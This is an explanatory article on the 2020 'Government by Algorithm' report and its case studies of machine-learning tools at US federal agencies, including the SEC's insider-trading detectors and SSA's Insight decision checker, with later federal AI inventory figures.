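# "Government by Algorithm": the case studies of AI tools in US federal agencies

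## The 2020 report and the agencies it studied

*Government by Algorithm* (2020) is a study of how US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford University wrote it with Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was then a visiting professor at Stanford and a justice of the Supreme Court of California. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements, commissioned the report. Stanford Law School (2020) announced it on February 18, 2020, and credited 35 students with research assistance. The views in the report are the authors' own and not necessarily those of ACUS, which later issued its own advice on AI.

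By 2020, scholars had written a good deal about how government should regulate AI but little about how government used it. "Government by Algorithm" was meant to fill that gap, and it takes no general position on whether any particular use is a good idea. It presents evidence from a survey of public sources and a set of case studies, then analyzes law and policy.

"Government by Algorithm" uses "AI" to mean machine learning, in which engineers derive a program's behavior from data instead of writing every rule by hand. The most common form is supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on past cases with known outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new ones. For example, they train a spam filter on messages that people have marked as junk or not junk. Whether a message really is junk is the ground truth, which engineers need to train the filter properly and to test it.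 A wedding invitation in the junk folder is a false positive, and a scam in the inbox is a false negative. Unsupervised learning looks for groups or outliers in data without known outcomes, as when a phone groups photographs of the same face before anyone has named the person.

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees, for example by averaging them, with each tree built from a different random part of the data. Neural networks are models with layers of adjustable numerical weights, and "deep learning" means networks with many layers, such as the one behind a phone's dictation feature. These networks often produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, texts or images, with similar items having similar numbers. In an online store's search engine, "sofa" and "couch" have nearly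 the same numbers, so a customer who types one finds both.

### The survey and the case studies

The survey for "Government by Algorithm" started from the Conference's list of roughly 300 agencies. The team dropped 125 with fewer than 400 employees and 21 military and intelligence bodies, which left 142. From January to August 2019, the team searched agency websites, press releases, congressional testimony and similar public sources, and counted a use case wherever an agency had deployed machine learning for a core function or had considered doing so.

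"Government by Algorithm" found 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45% of those it studied. That percentage includes agencies that had only planned a tool. Agencies had fully deployed 53 of the 157. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the use cases. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the Department of Justice, had 12, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had 10. Supervised learning made up nearly 71% of the use cases.

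Agency staff had built 84 of the tools (53%), which surprised the authors because most writing on the subject concerned contractors. *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho et al., 2020), a short summary they published that September, includes this finding among its main points.

Computer scientists on the team also tried to rate how sophisticated each tool was. They rated a simple statistical model as lower in sophistication, a carefully tuned random forest as medium, and deep learning as higher. Only 12% of the use cases clearly earned the top rating. For 61%, the public documents had too little detail to support any rating, so the true share could be higher. Among the tools the team could rate, 31% earned the top rating. The team doubted that many of the unrated tools were advanced, but had no way to check.

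"Government by Algorithm" has seven case-study chapters on eight agencies, two of which share a chapter. The case studies use interviews with federal officials to add to the public record. They were chosen to show a range of tasks and techniques, with a preference for uses that were "especially impactful or promising". They are therefore not a representative sample, and any bias is probably toward the better tools. Much of the evidence on performance also comes from the agencies themselves.

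### Four agencies and the decisions they make

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws on stocks, bonds and investment advice. More than 7,000 companies file financial statements with it, some hundreds of pages long, and its staff can investigate only a fraction of possible violations. The SEC's tools flag filings, trades and advisers for a closer look, and the staff decide whether to pursue a case.

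Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls who and what enters the United States. Its officers check that travelers match their documents, screen them against criminal and terrorist watchlists, and choose which people, vehicles and containers to inspect more closely. CBP uses facial recognition to identify travelers and a risk-rating system to help choose whom to inspect.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) decides claims for disability benefits in five steps. It first rejects claimants who already do substantial paid work, and then those who have no severe impairment that will last at least twelve months or end in death. At the third step, it grants the claim if the impairment matches or equals one on an official list. If not, SSA asks whether the claimant can still do their past work, and finally whether they can do any other work, given their age, education and experience. It grants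 the claim if they can do neither.

A disability claim to the Social Security Administration (SSA) can go through four levels. A state office makes the first decision, and a different examiner reconsiders it if the claimant objects. The claimant can then ask for a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official whom the law protects from agency pressure when deciding cases. The final level within SSA is the Appeals Council. In 2016 SSA received more than 2.5 million claims, and claimants took almost 700,000 to the hearing level, where waits could exceed two years. Some judges granted more than 90% of claims and others fewer than 10%. SSA has tried software that moves strong claims forward, groups similar appeals and flags possible errors in draft decisions.

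The Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first classifies each application under one or more of over 250,000 codes for patents or 4,000 design codes for trademarks. A patent examiner then searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that can show an invention is obvious or not new. A trademark examiner searches for earlier marks that buyers might confuse with the new one. The examiner grants or refuses the application based on that search and must give reasons for a refusal. Patent examiners have an average of 19 hours per application. Unlike a Social Security judge, who decides on a closed record of evidence, a patent examiner has to search publications from around the world, so most of USPTO's experiments dealt with classification and search.

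### Drug reports, public comments and mail trucks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm to patients who have taken a drug. It received more than 1.8 million in 2017, mostly from manufacturers, and much of their content was free text. In one pilot, FDA analysts used two decades of reports on liver failure to test several methods of predicting which cases had a serious outcome. A decision tree did best, with 91% true positives and 4.9% false positives, but FDA officials conceded that the pilot's results were not accurate enough to deploy. A more basic problem is that every report concerns a harm. Analysts can count the liver-failure patients who took a drug but not the people who took it and stayed well, so they cannot tell whether a high count means that the drug is dangerous or just widely used.

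A second FDA pilot, with researchers from Stanford, had the more modest aim of ranking reports by the probability that they held useful information about a safety problem. Three safety evaluators judged a sample of reports by how likely it was that the drug had caused the harm, and the team trained models to predict those judgments. Reviewers could use the ranking to decide what to read first, although the predictions remained quite uncertain. Engstrom and colleagues thought ranking reports was the more promising use of the data. They also raised the cheaper possibility of making manufacturers fill in standard fields, which would remove the need to mine free text.

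The chapter on public comments focuses on notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to roll back its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and received more than 21 million comments. The consultancy Emprata carried out the analysis in the case study for an industry group, Broadband for America, rather than for the FCC. Emprata found that only 8% of the comments were unique and that the ten most common texts made up 66% of the total. Its analysts sorted the 500 most common texts by hand, applied keyword rules to most of the rest, and used machine learning only for the final 1%, with 95.2% accuracy.

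None of this settled what the public thought. Most comments opposed the rollback, but Emprata's conclusion would have reversed if it had excluded foreign comments, duplicates and those from fake e-mail domains. An agency faces more legal risk than a consultancy because the law requires it to consider relevant comments. A filter that misclassifies a substantive comment as a bot's, or misinterprets slang or sarcasm, could give a rule's opponents grounds to challenge it in court.

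The chapter also covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because it faced a similar problem of volume, having received more than 1.5 million complaints since July 2011. The bureau sorted complaints by subject using topic modeling, an unsupervised method that finds words that tend to occur together. Other software removed personal details before publication, and two people then checked the result.

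The Postal Service tested self-driving vehicles in two projects. Under a 2017 grant, researchers at the University of Michigan built a van for rural routes that drives itself between mailboxes while the carrier sorts the mail. The carrier drives on the way to the route and at intersections. The researchers tried the van only on a test track. In May 2019, TuSimple began a pilot in which self-driving trucks, with human drivers aboard, hauled postal trailers between Phoenix and Dallas on five round trips. TuSimple reported early deliveries and no traffic incidents. "Government by Algorithm" gives about 22 hours for each round trip, compared with 48 for human drivers with rest stops. At more than 1,000 miles each way, that would mean an average speed above 90 miles an hour, so the 22 hours must be for one direction. Both projects left open who should pay after a crash and whether the Privacy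 Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals, covers images captured by cameras on mail trucks.

### What followed

In December 2020 the Conference adopted a statement, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on *Government by Algorithm* and a second commissioned report. The statement set out issues for agencies to consider when they adopt or modify AI systems, including transparency, harmful bias and the danger of handing too much of a decision to a machine. The Conference later adopted recommendations on computer-generated comments (2021), automated legal guidance (2022) and the review of existing rules (2023).

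*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, which the Conference adopted on December 12, 2024, covers tools like the SEC's. The Conference advises agencies to consider whether officials can understand and explain a tool's output, to train the staff who rely on it, and to list on their websites the tools that they meaningfully use to find violations. When an agency notifies a company of a step in an investigation or audit, it should also specify whether an algorithm provided a meaningful basis for that step. The Conference does not include hold-out benchmarking, which Engstrom and colleagues proposed in the 2020 report. Under that proposal, an agency reserves a random sample of cases for people to decide without the tool and then compares the results with the tool's. The Conference asks agencies only to consider how developers trained and tested a tool.

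Agencies now publish lists of their own AI uses. An executive order from the end of the first Trump administration introduced the requirement, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published the newest consolidated inventory, which covers 2025, in April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, as Government Executive reported in *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services has the most, with 447. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

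The rate of growth depends on the starting point. Government Executive reports an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had begun to include research projects and had not greatly changed its actual use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) can lower the count, because it allows agencies to report common commercial products together instead of one by one. The jump from 157 to 3,611 does not measure growth since 2019, because the Stanford team counted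 only the machine learning it could find in public sources.

Part of the change is real. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282 across 11 agencies between 2023 and 2024. None of the tools in the 2020 case studies was generative AI.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses in the 2025 inventory as "high-impact", which means they must follow minimum risk-management practices for them. The label applies only where AI is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies exempted 110 uses that would otherwise have carried the label, many because they did not meet that condition. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that she found the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's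 AI policies, said it would be much easier to tell whether AI was part of a decision at all than whether it was a principal basis. The definition matters for tools like those at the SEC, SSA and USPTO in 2020, where an official saw the software's output but made the final decision.

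## Tools that rank suspects and cases at the SEC, the border and Social Security

In 2019, SEC staff had four machine-learning tools to help them choose whom to investigate. One covered companies' accounts, two insider trading and one investment advisers. Insider trading is, roughly, buying or selling a stock based on important information that the public does not have and that the trader has a duty not to use.

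### Four tools at the SEC

The Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA) was a dashboard of about 200 measures for finding unusual patterns in companies' financial reports. It included a random forest that predicted suspect "earnings management", the practice of adjusting accounts so that profits look higher or steadier. SEC staff trained it on old filings, treating restatements (corrections to published earnings) and past enforcement actions as signs of misconduct. Enforcement staff considered its predictions alongside the other measures when deciding which companies to look into.

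ARTEMIS, the Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System, was designed to catch people who repeatedly trade on inside information. It started with Form 8-Ks, the public reports that companies must file when something important happens between their regular reports. SEC software sorted these forms by event, such as a takeover, the firing of a chief executive or a decision on a new drug. A supervised model then picked out events and market movements that might deserve investigation, and an examiner reviewed the results.

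If the examiner suspected insider trading, staff sent brokers a "bluesheet" request for all trades in the stock over a chosen period. A bluesheet gives the price and date of each trade and the trader's name, address and Social Security number. ARTEMIS compared the new records with the more than six billion from all earlier requests and flagged traders whose behavior deviated from the general pattern or from their own history. The method was unsupervised because nobody has a reliable list of who has and hasn't traded on inside information.

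The SEC used ATLAS, the Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System, to look for first-time offenders, who are harder to find because they have no record of suspicious trades. Staff computed about half a dozen features from the bluesheets. The SEC has not disclosed them, but Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, suggest likely ones: how often the person trades this stock and others, how large the trade was compared with the person's usual trades, and how soon the announcement followed. The model was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of one kind and treats anything outside it as unusual. Staff trained it on traders who had lost money, then applied it to those who had made money. Those who fell outside the boundary became suspects for investigators to examine.

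The Form ADV Fraud Predictor used a form filed each year by investment advisers who manage more than $25 million. The form covers their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, partly in free text. Software extracted the text from PDF files, and a topic model found the themes in each filing. A random forest then rated each adviser as high, medium or low priority. SEC staff had trained it on advisers whom colleagues had referred to the enforcement division, and they added information from interviews and site visits. Staff received the high-priority names, along with a rough measure of which features had mattered most.

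Scott Bauguess (2017), in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*, a speech he gave as the SEC's acting chief economist, described what seems to be an earlier version of the adviser tool. He also explained why the SEC had turned to topic models, which don't require staff to choose terms in advance. After the financial crisis, staff had counted mentions of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, to see whether company filings could have served as an early warning. Mentions didn't rise sharply until 2009, when the crisis was well under way, and even an earlier rise would have helped only if someone had known to count that term.

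### ATLAS in an invented example

Suppose 1,000 people trade a company's stock in the ten days before a takeover announcement sends the price up. The 400 who bet on a fall lose money, and the 600 who bought make money. The model uses two features: the size of the trade relative to the person's usual trade, and the number of days before the news. Most of the losers traded between half and twice their usual amount, on days spread evenly over the period. The boundary encloses 98% of the losers. Here are four of the winners.

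| Trader | Size of trade | Days before the news | Had inside information? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual | 9 | No | Not flagged |
| B | 20 times usual | 1 | Yes | Flagged |
| C | 15 times usual | 1 | No, was investing an inheritance | False positive |
| D | Usual | 9 | Yes | False negative |

If innocent winners trade just as the losers did, about 2% of them will also be outside the boundary. That is around 12 people, whether the true number of insiders is three or zero. SEC staff could enclose more of the losers to reduce the false positives, but then they would miss more insiders.

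Using losers as the model of innocence makes sense because someone who knew about the takeover would not have bet against the stock. The losing group therefore contains few insiders, and the SEC gets a set of presumably honest traders without investigating each one. The assumption that honest winners behave like the losers is weaker. An investor who has studied a company closely may place a larger bet than usual and be right more often. Insiders can also lose money, for example when a stock falls despite the good earnings they knew about. Their trades then become part of what the model treats as normal.

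### Evidence that the tools work

Engstrom and colleagues found some testing at the SEC, but none they considered rigorous. In a back-test, which applies a model to past events, ATLAS flagged all or nearly all proven cases of insider trading. This result means little without the number of innocent people flagged, because a model that flagged every trader would also have found all the proven cases. Those cases may also be the most obvious ones, since investigators had managed to catch them.

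SEC technologists worked with one regional enforcement office to see how often problems flagged by the Form ADV tool held up on examination. This tests for false positives but doesn't measure how many dishonest advisers received a low rating. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the tool's ratings with investigators' independent judgment of the filings it had not flagged.

The only performance figure comes from Bauguess, who said that in back-tests the adviser models were "five times better than random" at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. How useful that is depends on how common such filings are. If 1 in 100 merits a referral, then 5 in 100 of the model's picks do, and the other 95 are false alarms. If 1 in 10 does, half of the picks do. Bauguess did not give the base rate, though he acknowledged that innocent behavior often explains a high risk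 score. The measure also depends on what SEC staff thought worth referring in the past, and fraud, as Bauguess put it, is something "you don't see" until someone finds it.

For CIRA there is only the staff's own report that the model helped them use their time better.

None of these tests measures false negatives, and human review does not catch them either, because investigators mostly look at what the tool has flagged. Hold-out benchmarking would help. Suppose examiners reviewed 500 randomly chosen advisers without seeing the ratings and found serious problems at 20. If the tool had rated 8 of those 20 as low priority, the SEC would have a first estimate that it was missing about 40% of the problems, although a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. The Internal Revenue Service has long had data of this kind from random tax audits, but the SEC had none.

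Engstrom and Ho discuss several weaknesses of benchmarking. Examiners who have worked with a tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, and so miss what it misses. Those who like or fear the tool may work less or more carefully than usual. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams that include people with experience from before the tool. Benchmarking is harder for insider trading than for adviser misconduct, because few people in a random sample of traders would be guilty and an investigator could easily miss those who were. The sample would have to be very large, and the tool would still be compared with human judgment rather than the truth.

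### Partial data, old habits and gaming

Bluesheets contain only trades that SEC staff already had a reason to ask about. ARTEMIS and ATLAS therefore compared suspicious trades with other suspicious trades rather than with the whole market, which could make the tools less accurate. The records also had errors. In 2016 the SEC fined Citigroup $7 million for 2,382 faulty bluesheets over 15 years, and the bank blamed the errors on a coding mistake.

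The expected remedy was the consolidated audit trail, a database of every order, quote, change, cancellation and trade in US stocks and options. The SEC approved the plan in November 2016. Exchanges were to start reporting a year later, and brokers over the following two years, but in February 2020 Engstrom and colleagues still described full operation as being in the future. They expected the trail to collect 58 billion records a day, nearly ten times as many as the whole ARTEMIS database held. They thought access to these records would make both tools substantially more accurate. The trail would show the SEC what ordinary trading looks like, but the agency would still lack ground truth, because even a complete record of trades does not show what each trader knew.

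If investigators have always concentrated on one type of adviser, a model trained on their referrals will give that type high risk scores, examiners will find more violations there, and those findings will go into the next round of training. Researchers have documented this feedback loop in predictive policing, where software can send officers back to the same neighborhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. Violators also change their methods, and a model that detects last year's tax shelter will miss a new one unless the two are similar. Random samples help with both problems because they include cases that neither the model nor the investigators would have selected.

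Secrecy protects the tools to some extent, because an adviser who knew which phrases raised its rating could leave them out or bury an awkward disclosure in standard text. Engstrom and colleagues worried that such evasion would favor large firms, whose computer scientists could work out how the SEC's model behaves, and leave smaller firms with more than their share of the scrutiny. The concern is plausible, but they offered no evidence that any firm had done this. The risk makes disclosure a trade-off for an enforcement agency, though listing a tool's existence and purpose, as the Conference later recommended, gives away much less than publishing its features.

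### Review by courts and by investigators

Courts rarely review an agency's choice of whom to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution wanted the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, and the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. The presumption has exceptions, mainly where Congress has required enforcement and set a standard for it. A company that the SEC pursues cannot challenge how the agency selected it until the case is over. If the company wins, it usually has nothing left to challenge, because the law does not treat the cost of defending oneself as an injury. If it loses, a court may well treat a flaw in the algorithm as harmless error, since the violation was real.

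Engstrom and Ho suggest that the reasoning of *Chaney* may leave room for courts to review enforcement algorithms. The Court noted that an agency's action gives judges a focus for review, which a failure to act often does not. An algorithm might supply that focus because it has a written objective and applies it to every case. On this view, replacing investigators' private judgment with software could make enforcement easier to review. But *Chaney* also rests on the idea that agencies know best how to use limited resources, and using an algorithm does not weaken that idea. The argument would also expose simple, readable models to review while protecting opaque ones, which is the reverse of what most people would want.

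A court could also treat the algorithm as a binding rule, which an agency must put through notice and comment. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), a federal appeals court did this with a model that the Environmental Protection Agency used to predict levels of hazardous waste, even though the agency called it one of many tools. Other courts have found that policies that left officials less discretion were not binding rules, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule on a tool like ATLAS.

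In practice, the most effective demand for explanations came from the SEC's own investigators. They could choose whether to use the tools, and a bare "high risk" rating based on dozens of pages of text often didn't persuade them. They wanted to know which passage had caused the rating, so the technologists had to work on explanations. The Form ADV tool provided a list of features ranked by "Gini importance", a standard measure for random forests. In its usual form, this measure describes the forest as a whole, so it shows which features tend to matter across all advisers, not why one adviser got a high rating. The pressure from investigators would weaken if the SEC made the tools compulsory.

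### The SEC's AI program in 2025 and 2026

An SEC web page (SEC, 2024), last reviewed or updated on October 6, 2026, does not show whether CIRA, ARTEMIS, ATLAS or the Form ADV tool is still in service. It announces an inventory of the agency's AI uses for 2025, but the page itself lists no individual tools. It also describes a task force that the SEC created in August 2025 to speed up its use of AI. The page uses the name "SI Task Force" because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

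The SEC has continued this kind of work. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach to AI*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the task force was using AI to assess risks for examinations, detect possible fraud and speed up the review of disclosures. He added that an algorithm's output alone could not justify an enforcement action, as Bauguess had also said in 2017.

### Travelers and cargo at the border

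CBP's Automated Targeting System rates the risk of every person, vehicle and container that crosses the border. Its data on air passengers include watchlists, criminal records, payment details, seat locations, baggage and meal preferences. A meal preference can reveal a traveler's religion, so a score may reflect religion even if nobody enters religion as a feature.

In 2020 it was unclear how CBP produced the ratings. The agency denied using machine-learning risk scores for passengers and said that it compared their details with watchlists and with patterns from earlier investigations. Its parent department also described the passenger system as a set of rules. Yet a 2009 lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had revealed internal references to "risk-scored" passenger information. In 2012 the department hired the contractor Metron to develop automated screening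 for unusual behavior, and in 2018 it paid another company, DataRobot, to start testing a machine-learning prototype for assessing travelers. These contracts show that the department was interested in using machine learning on passengers, but they don't show that officers relied on it. Outsiders could at least debate the methods and tests behind the SEC's tools, whereas "Government by Algorithm" has no performance figures for the border system.

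### Faster decisions on disability claims

SSA used predictions to decide which claims to handle first, and a high score helped the claimant. In its Quick Disability Determination process, used for first decisions by state offices, a model scored each new claim on factors such as medical history, treatment and symptoms. Claims that were likely to be granted and had easily available evidence went to a special unit. From 2010, an examiner there could grant a claim without consulting a medical expert, but still had to consult one before denying it.

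A false positive in this system used up some staff time, while a false negative made a disabled person wait longer, perhaps borrowing money to live on, although SSA would eventually make back payments. The model could only score claims filed electronically, and Engstrom and Ho note that people who file this way differ demographically from those who do not. SSA put the process through notice and comment but told the public little about the model beyond the general factors it would consider.

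A separate model moved strong cases forward in the queue for hearings before administrative law judges. It was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent of one another once the outcome is known:

P(grant | age, impairment) ∝ P(grant) × P(age | grant) × P(impairment | grant)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The shortcut makes the model easy to train on little data, but age and impairment are not independent. Arthritis, for instance, is more common among older people, so the model may partly count the same fact twice for a 60-year-old with arthritis. That tends to make its probabilities too high or too low.

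SSA officials reported that the model marked 10% of cases as likely to be granted in full, compared with a usual rate of 2.5 to 3%. The usual rate probably covers only grants without a hearing, since some judges approved more than 90% of claims. On review, SSA granted significantly fewer cases than the model had marked, and Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the model might need recalibration. An overconfident model can still rank cases sensibly, and SSA removed the most direct cause of automation bias by not showing the probabilities to the adjudicators who decided the cases.

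The Appeals Council, SSA's final level of review, tried a clustering tool that grouped similar cases by features such as age, impairment and state, without predicting their outcomes. Disability law has about 2,000 possible case types, and staff received cases at random, so they constantly had to switch between sets of rules. Because of concerns about unequal workloads, cases were still assigned at random, and the tool only suggested an order for each person to work through theirs.

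Engstrom and colleagues say SSA reported 12% less processing time and 7.5% fewer cases returned for correction. Engstrom and Ho, writing the same year, give a 7% gain in productivity and 12.5% fewer errors. The figures are similar, but the larger one is for speed in the first account and for accuracy in the second, so somebody may have switched them. SSA compared branches whose chiefs chose to use the tool with branches whose chiefs did not, and the more motivated branches may have improved anyway. Since SSA already assigned cases at random, it could easily have tested whether the tool caused the improvement by also choosing at random which staff received the suggested order.

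## Tools that read text for Social Security judges and patent examiners

SSA's case-ordering tools used a few recorded facts about each claim, such as the claimant's age and impairment. Another SSA program, Insight, analyzes the text of decisions. At the hearing level, staff run it on a draft before the administrative law judge issues the decision. Appeals Council staff, one level up, run it on decisions judges have already issued, to find errors that might justify sending a case back.

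### How Insight checks a decision

Insight takes facts from SSA's records system, including the claimant's date of birth, the type of claim and the date the claimant says the disability began. It then extracts the findings and reasons from the text of the decision. It can use this information to raise more than 30 quality flags, each an alert about one kind of possible error. The user decides whether a flag is correct and what to do about it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), Insight never recommends a remedy, and it displays a reminder to treat its output only as a starting point.

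Software can raise some flags using only a written rule. Suppose a writer types "20 CFR 404.15200" instead of "20 CFR 404.1520", the regulation that sets out the five steps of a disability decision. The software can recognize the citation by its pattern, look up the number in a list of real regulations and raise a flag when it finds no match. This check will not catch the mistake if the writer types 404.1521 instead, because that regulation exists.

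A flag that is harder to generate compares what claimants can still do with the demands of a job. Suppose a judge finds that a woman can lift no more than 10 pounds, but denies her claim because she could work as a mail clerk. Insight has to find the lifting limit and the job in the decision, then check the job's requirements in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a federal catalog of jobs. If the *Dictionary* lists 20 pounds for that job, the denial is inconsistent with the judge's own finding.

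A written rule can easily find "can lift 10 pounds" but may miss "cannot handle anything heavier than a gallon of milk". SSA's developers therefore added statistical classifiers as a fallback and trained them on fairly small sets of examples. Several flags use logistic regression, which gives each feature of a passage a weight and turns the total into a probability. The most advanced part of Insight labels words by part of speech and predicts whether a decision contradicts itself.

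None of this was deep learning, which at the time usually needed far more labeled examples. Labeling is expensive because only lawyers who know disability law can do it. "Government by Algorithm" suggested starting from a language model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text and would need fewer labeled decisions.

SSA's standard procedures make the task easier. Writers use templates that put the same findings in the same order, so Insight can look for the step-two finding under the step-two heading. The Appeals Council had also turned disability policy into a decision tree with about 2,000 types of case. Each path requires certain findings. For example, a denial at step five requires a finding about other jobs, which a grant at step three does not need.

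The checks depend on one another, so one misread word can cause several false flags. SSA uses optical character recognition to turn images of pages into text. If that software misread "hip" as "lip", the checks might flag a correct decision twice, once for a limit on walking with no medical cause and once for comparing the impairment with the wrong entry on SSA's official list.

SSA includes a flag only if it is more than 80% accurate, but Engstrom and colleagues do not say how the agency measures accuracy. If the figure is the share of alerts that are correct, almost one alert in five could be false. If it is the share of all decisions that a flag classifies correctly, it reveals little about rare errors. For an error that occurs in 5% of decisions, a flag that never appeared would be 95% accurate.

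### Building Insight inside the agency

Gerald Ray was a senior appeals judge and later deputy executive director of the office that does the Appeals Council's work. The office could hire only attorneys, so Ray looked for ones who also knew statistics or programming. Senior officials had turned down early requests for more staff. The office instead raised productivity, from 94 completed cases per employee in 2009 to 161 in 2017, and used some of the time it gained for data projects it did not advertise.

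Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney who had spent years deciding cases, proposed Insight in 2015. He said he had developed "the flags that I wanted to have available as an adjudicator". Some features needed legal knowledge more than advanced programming. For instance, Insight uses the claimant's ZIP code to find SSA rulings that explain how the agency will follow a regional federal court that disagrees with national policy. It also calculates appeal deadlines, allowing for weekends and holidays.

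SSA later spent millions of dollars turning Glaze's prototype into a system for thousands of users. By the time of the 2020 report, Appeals Council staff had used it 200,000 times since August 2017, and hearing-level staff about 70,000 times since October 2018. The number of decisions it was run on is probably smaller, at least at the hearing level, where SSA's 2018 usage reports counted repeated runs on the same decision separately.

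Ray and Glaze, who helped write the 2022 account, know the history well but are assessing their own work. They report better quality and faster processing but acknowledge that formal evaluation has been limited.

### The 2019 audit

SSA's Office of the Inspector General, which audits the agency from within, examined Insight in 2018. Its report, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), includes a survey of 633 employees who had access to the software. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used Insight on at least one case.

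| Answer | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing staff (70) | All users (274) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags are accurate | 163 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 219 (80%) |
| Flags are useful | 155 (76%) | 48 (69%) | 203 (74%) |
| Work is faster | 75 (37%) | 7 (10%) | 82 (30%) |
| No change in speed | 66 (32%) | 32 (46%) | 98 (36%) |
| Work is slower | 15 (7%) | 16 (23%) | 31 (11%) |
| Other answer on speed | 48 (24%) | 15 (21%) | 63 (23%) |

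"Government by Algorithm" cites an overall figure of 30% for time savings, but the results were very different at the hearing level, where more than twice as many users said Insight slowed them down as said it sped them up. A likely reason, given by one user, is that most of the feedback came after the writer had finished the draft, so correcting an error meant rewriting part of it. The extra time could still be worthwhile if it prevented a later appeal.

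These answers show what users thought of the flags, but not how often the flags were right. A user may accept a false flag or fail to notice an error that Insight missed. One respondent described a decision with several legal errors, none of which Insight had flagged. More than half of the employees surveyed did not reply, and their experience may have been different.

The Appeals Council's staff studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all analysts could use Insight. Reviewers returned 12.6% of users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of other analysts' cases. Users also finished a case 4.7 days sooner on average and recorded 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for other analysts. As with the clustering tool, however, more careful staff may have been more likely to use Insight. The higher error count could mean that users found more real errors or that they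 accepted false flags. The lower return rate favors the first explanation, although reviewers sometimes used Insight too and could have accepted the same false flags.

A second internal study found that, for two of the flags, more than 86% of alerts were correct. This figure, called precision, does not measure how many errors the flags missed.

For hearings, the auditors could not determine whether Insight had improved decisions or reduced how many the Appeals Council sent back. SSA's 2017 plan had predicted fewer returned cases, but in February 2019 the agency told the auditors that it could not guarantee this. A large reduction was also unlikely because SSA required hearing-level writers to use Insight only for fully favorable decisions, which claimants have little reason to appeal, and left it optional for denials. The Appeals Council reviews some favorable decisions on its own initiative,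 but in 2014 and 2015 it checked only 1.6% of them before payment.

The auditors recommended that SSA develop measures of whether Insight was meeting its goals, decide whether Appeals Council analysts should have to use it, and have its disability policy office review the flags, which that office had not yet checked against SSA policy. SSA agreed to all three.

### Judges' independence and outdated jobs

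Staff with heavy caseloads may come to rely on Insight too much. A writer may correct what it flags and stop looking for other errors, including kinds it doesn't check for, and a judge may then review the corrected draft less carefully. "Government by Algorithm" describes this as a risk of automation bias but cites no test of it. SSA could test for it by inserting known errors into practice drafts, some that Insight flags and some that it doesn't, and comparing how many staff find with and without the tool.

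Insight could also affect judges' independence. Courts have ruled that some of SSA's earlier attempts to make judges more consistent through internal oversight violated that independence. SSA made Insight compulsory only for the writers who draft decisions, not for the judges. That avoids a direct conflict, but a writer may still change a judge's reasoning to remove a flag. Checking only grants could make staff more cautious about granting claims than about denying them. SSA can argue for some extra checking of grants, because claimants can appeal denials but no opposing party appeals grants.

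The policy office's absence also matters legally. A flag that only marks a citation to a nonexistent regulation does not change the law. But SSA's policies are often vague, so a developer has to choose one interpretation to turn a policy into code. If staff then treat that interpretation as binding, it may amount to a new rule, which could require notice and comment.

"Government by Algorithm" compares this problem with state benefit programs in which an algorithm effectively changed who was eligible. Some courts found that the states had violated notice-and-comment requirements and claimants' right to due process. The paper also raises the question for SSA's fast track for strong claims, which apparently excluded disabilities that had begun before a certain date, a criterion that neither the statute nor the regulations explicitly mentioned. SSA could reply that the fast track is a matter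 of internal organization, which is exempt from notice and comment.

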